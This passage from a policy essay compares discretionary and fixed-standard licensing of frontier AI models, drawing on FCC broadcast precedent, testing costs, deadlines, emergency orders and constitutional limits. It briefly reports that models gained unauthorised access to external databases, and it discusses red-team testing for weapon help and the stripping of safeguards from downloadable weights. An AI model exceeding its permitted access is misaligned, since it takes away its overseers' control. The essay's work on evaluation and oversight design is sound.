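An agency that ranks applicants may pick a winner even when none of them is good. In *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, which concerned KHJ-TV in Los Angeles, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the FCC could see the two applicants as "essentially equally poor contenders". The court added that the agency might well have rejected both, but RKO kept the channel. A fixed standard that each applicant must meet can therefore be stricter than a ranking. It also helps newcomers, who can find out what they must achieve before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

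Testers have to be able to measure the standard. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July text of the FRONTIER Act used "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as the benchmark for auditing the largest developers. This meant enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Congress applied that test to every applicant, a company with 100 million customers could claim larger benefits than a newcomer whose model was equally dangerous.

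The July text set numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Testers cannot count these harms before they happen, so a pass mark would need a substitute measure, such as the share of attempts in which skilled testers get useful help with a biological weapon.

A published standard gives developers no reason to do better than the pass mark, and it may not cover new dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. An agency could reduce these problems by publishing the pass mark but not the test questions, and by reviewing the standard on a fixed schedule.

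### Testing the model instead of crediting experience

After 1965, the FCC gave experience little weight when awarding new licenses. An AI agency could do the same and rely on tests of the finished model and its safeguards.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides AI development into setting up hardware, training a model and deploying it, and suggests that government could license each stage separately. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Officials would have no model to test before training, but they could check the data centre's security. A newcomer could then rent space in an approved data centre instead of proving that it could build a secure one.

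Smith described AI evaluation in January 2024 as "very much in its infancy", and some of the gaps remain. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Officials who do not trust a test will look for other reassurance, and a company's experience is easy to find. They could instead test the company's competence, for example by staging a mock security breach and timing the staff's response. A new company with good staff could pass on its first attempt.

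### When a safety record should count

An AI agency could adopt the FCC's 1965 rule for first awards, which counted a past record only if it was unusually good or bad. An ordinary clean record would then give a developer no advantage, but a serious incident would count against it.

The difficulty is that even an ordinary safety record is evidence. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. A careful developer has a serious incident with 2 per cent of its models, and a careless one with 20 per cent. Officials cannot tell directly which developers are careful, but they have a test that careful developers' models pass 90 per cent of the time and careless developers' models 30 per cent. In the table, a pass is evidence only of how careful the developer is.

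| Developer | Risk of a serious incident before the test | Risk after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no earlier models | 11% | 6.5% |
| Five earlier models, no incidents | 7% | 4% |
| Five earlier models, one incident | 17% | 13% |

If the agency accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent, it should approve the newcomer and the developer with a clean record, and refuse the developer with an incident on its record. The 1965 rule gives that result. An agency that ignored records would estimate the same 6.5 per cent risk for all three and would license them all, including the one with the incident.

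The 1965 rule works less well if the agency accepts a risk of at most 5 per cent. The developer with the clean record meets that limit, but the agency can tell this only from the record, so it would wrongly refuse the developer if it ignored the record. The rule would also work badly in a contest for a single licence, because the agency would have no reason to prefer the safer developer.

A better test would remove much of the conflict. If careless developers' models passed only 5 per cent of the time, a newcomer that passed would have a risk of about 3 per cent and would meet even the stricter limit. Until tests are that good, an agency with a strict limit should probably give some credit for a clean record and publish how much credit it gives.

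The agency should also give more weight to the seriousness and rate of a company's incidents than to their total number, because a company with many users has more chances for something to go wrong. If every reported incident hurt a company's next application, companies would have a reason to hide incidents. The agency should therefore treat concealment more severely than an incident that the company reported and fixed. There is a precedent in RKO's loss of its Boston licence, which the court upheld because the company had lacked candour.

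### Access to tests and help with their cost

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that mandatory evaluation could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier, depending on the threshold and on who pays. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes lowering the cost of complying through free compliance software, grants for academic and non-profit developers, and "sandboxes", which usually means supervised trials under lighter rules. Free software is the safest of these because it lowers costs without lowering the standard. A sandbox for a dangerous model would be safe only if the model could be contained within it.

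Government could also spread the cost of testing. Suppose each model's test costs $10 million. Four large developers each spend $5 billion a year on research and submit two models, while two newcomers each spend $200 million and submit one. If each developer pays for its own tests, testing takes 5 per cent of a newcomer's research budget and 0.4 per cent of a large developer's. A levy of 0.49 per cent on research spending would cover the $100 million cost of all ten tests. Each newcomer would then pay about $1 million instead of $10 million, and each large developer $24.5 million instead of $20 million.

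Under such a levy, the largest developers would provide nearly all the agency's testing budget, so Congress should set the rate by law to stop them from bargaining over it. The agency could still hold every developer to the same pass mark. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends duties that match the risk and that organisations have the resources to meet. Those aims conflict when a small company builds a very dangerous model. In that case, helping the company pay for tests is safer than giving it easier ones.

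Newcomers also need to know how the tests work. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government's testing centre, CAISI, develop methods with the leading developers and use measurements those developers supply. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a neutral law would in effect become "an industry regime" if companies shaped its benchmarks. It recommends publishing the methods, validating them independently and giving the public body final authorship. CAISI could also give every registered developer the same practice tests on the same day. The real questions would have to stay secret, because publishing them would help companies train their models to pass without making them safer.

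CAISI will probably have to hire people from the frontier laboratories, because few others have the necessary skills. The institute suggests recusal rules and cooling-off periods. These would keep evaluators away from a former employer's applications, though they could still understand that employer's methods better than a newcomer's.

### Renewal on current evidence

A developer applying to renew a licence should get no credit for already holding it. The agency would apply its current standard to current test results, as it would for a first-time applicant. This would prevent anything like renewal expectancy from developing.

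The FCC defended renewal expectancy mainly by arguing that secure owners invest more. That argument is weaker for a threshold licence, because no rival can take the licence away and a developer keeps it as long as it meets the standard. The agency might still raise the standard after a developer had built a model. Congress could require a notice period before a higher standard took effect, with an exception for urgent dangers.

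Retesting every new version of a model would waste evaluators' time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly, which could mean about 50 tests a year for a single product. OpenAI's blueprint suggests clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. These would help a developer whose earlier version had passed, but that advantage would be justified because officials would already have evidence about a nearly identical model. The threshold should depend on changes in the model, such as a large increase in hacking ability, and not on how much officials trust the company.

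### If government caps the number of licences

A cap on the number of licenses would make applicants compete again, which would revive the argument for ranking them. The agency could avoid ranking by testing every applicant first and then holding an auction or a lottery among those that passed. An auction could include bidding credits for new entrants, as the FCC's did. The FCC did not fully check bidders' qualifications until after its auctions, but an AI agency should test first so that an unsafe developer could not drive up the price or delay the award.

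A percentage discount would do little, though, where one developer's budget can be more than 20 times another's. A lottery for a few reserved places would give qualified newcomers a better chance. To avoid the problems of the cellular lotteries, the agency could bar winners from selling their places and require them to use the places themselves.

Ignoring differences in safety could do the most harm here. If Congress capped frontier training because every large run was dangerous, it would presumably want the safest developers to do the work, and a lottery might not choose them. The agency could raise the pass mark until only the right number of applicants remained, but that would amount to ranking them. A lottery among applicants who met a high, fixed pass mark would be fairer to newcomers, but it would sometimes choose the second-safest applicant.

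### When the evaluator misses a deadline

Deadlines protect newcomers from long waits, but the law also has to specify what happens if the evaluators miss one. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI ran late.

Suppose an agency has two teams, each of which takes 30 days to test a model, and five models arrive on the same day. The teams finish two models by day 30, two more by day 60 and the last by day 90. If models are approved automatically after 60 days, the fifth reaches the public before the agency has tested it. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises the blueprint because the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI had the most models to test. Developers could gain by submitting models at the same time.

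Automatic refusal would be safer, but it would punish a company for the agency's delay. Officials could also use it to reject a model without explaining why. The institute prefers a time-limited extension. In the example, one 30-day extension would be enough to test all five models.

An extension should come with written reasons and a list of the tests still to do. If the extension also ran out, the agency could allow a release to a small group of monitored users, and the developer could ask a court to order a decision. Officials could get around any deadline by repeatedly asking for more information, so the law should let them pause the deadline only once, and only for information they had listed.

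The agency should give written reasons for every decision, so that outsiders can check for favouritism. It could publish them with dangerous details removed and give the court the full version.

Emergency orders need different rules, because waiting for a full hearing could be dangerous. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order that expires after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June.

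Limits like these can also protect a dangerous model, as critics of Anthropic's leaked draft warned. The July text was limited to "imminent" risks and made these orders the only federal power to restrict a model on that ground. An overworked agency could let an order lapse while the danger remained. One answer would be to keep an order in force until the hearing ended, provided the agency held the hearing promptly.

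### Legal limits on officials' discretion

American law already limits how much discretion an AI licensing agency could have. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency could not restrict frontier models generally without a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court relied on in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since the Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress could still leave technical details to the agency, but it would have to grant the main powers clearly.

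An agency must also give evidence for its criteria and apply them consistently. Otherwise, a court can strike them down as arbitrary and capricious, as the D.C. Circuit did with the integration criterion in *Bechtel*. Credit for experience could be challenged on the same grounds if the agency never checked whether experienced developers had fewer incidents.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may impose further limits. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of a language model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think that training algorithms probably do, because people read and discuss them, but that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, probably do not. If releasing a model did count as protected speech, a licence would be a form of prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before publication. Courts can allow a licensing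 system of that kind if it has:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- access to court review; and
- a burden on the government to justify refusing.

A court might not require these safeguards if the law regulated how developers released models without regard to content. But Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that strong protection applies. The 2026 federal review has unpublished standards and no stated route of appeal, so it would have trouble meeting these safeguards.

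The last safeguard fits badly with drug-style approval, in which a company has to show that its product is safe. Congress could divide the burden by requiring the developer to submit its model and pass the published tests, and then requiring the government to justify any refusal. This would help a newcomer that passed, because officials could not turn it down merely for being unfamiliar. Officials would also find it harder to refuse a model that passed every test but worried the experts.

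Safety tests for some dangers would be easier to defend in court than tests for others. If a test restricted particular content, such as weapon instructions, the government might have to show that the restriction was narrowly aimed at a compelling interest. Mark and Scher, writing in 2025, think that preventing biological weapons could qualify, but that some judges might find loss of control too speculative. The government could now offer more evidence of that risk. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues had reported that models had gained unauthorised access to external databases.

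Published standards are also slow to change. White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 days after it, and the comment period usually adds 30 to 60 days. Those steps could take up to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. The July FRONTIER text gave officials only 180 days to write its main rules.

Congress could exempt the agency from White House review or waive public comment, but public comment is often the only chance small developers have to object. The agency could instead adopt an urgent change immediately, and the change would expire after a year unless the agency confirmed it after public comment.

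### Three applicants under two sets of rules

Suppose three companies apply to release new models. Testers try to get dangerous help from each model, such as instructions for a major cyberattack, and record how often they succeed.

| | Established laboratory | Well-funded newcomer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier frontier models | Six | None | One |
| Serious incidents | Two, one with its cause still unfixed | None | None known |
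| Successful attempts with safeguards on | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Successful attempts with safeguards removed | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Form of release | Paid access | Paid access | Free download |

Under the discretionary rules, officials approve a release if it serves "the public interest". They may consider anything, have no deadline and need not give reasons.

Under the fixed rules, a model passes only if testers succeed in no more than 1 per cent of attempts. They test the model in the form people will receive. If the model is downloadable, they first remove its safeguards because, as Ball points out, anyone with a model's weights can do so, often with little computing power. A company that has had a serious incident must show independent testers that it has fixed the cause. The agency has 60 days to decide, with one extension of 30 days, and must give reasons that a court can review.

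| Applicant | Likely result under discretionary rules | Result under fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | Approval, with the incidents excused | Refusal until it fixes the cause |
| Well-funded newcomer | Requests for more evidence and a long wait | Approval within 90 days |
| Open-weight developer | Exemption or refusal | Refusal of the download; approval of paid access if it applies |

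The discretionary results are predictions. Officials who know the laboratory might trust its promise to fix the problem, but after a public scandal they might refuse it to avoid blame. They could legally approve the newcomer in a week, although the FDA's record suggests that a first-time applicant would wait longer.

If the laboratory fixed the cause of its incident, it would probably win approval under either set of rules. The main remaining benefit of the fixed rules would be a shorter and more certain wait for the newcomer. But the fixed rules would be riskier if the newcomer's model had a danger that the tests did not cover. A cautious official with discretion might have delayed the release after noticing that the newcomer's staff gave evasive answers. Under the fixed rules, the agency would have to approve the model and rely on an emergency order if something went wrong.

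The fixed rules are hardest on the open-weight developer, whose model becomes more dangerous than the others only when people download it. Officials with discretion might exempt the model, as the reported 2026 framework does for American open models. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, though he said this could change. A less capable model could pass the fixed test even with its safeguards removed.

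There is a safety reason for the stricter treatment. The developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it or monitor how they use it, and an emergency order would come too late. But stricter treatment would also push the developer into selling access, where it would compete directly with established laboratories that already have customers and data centres.
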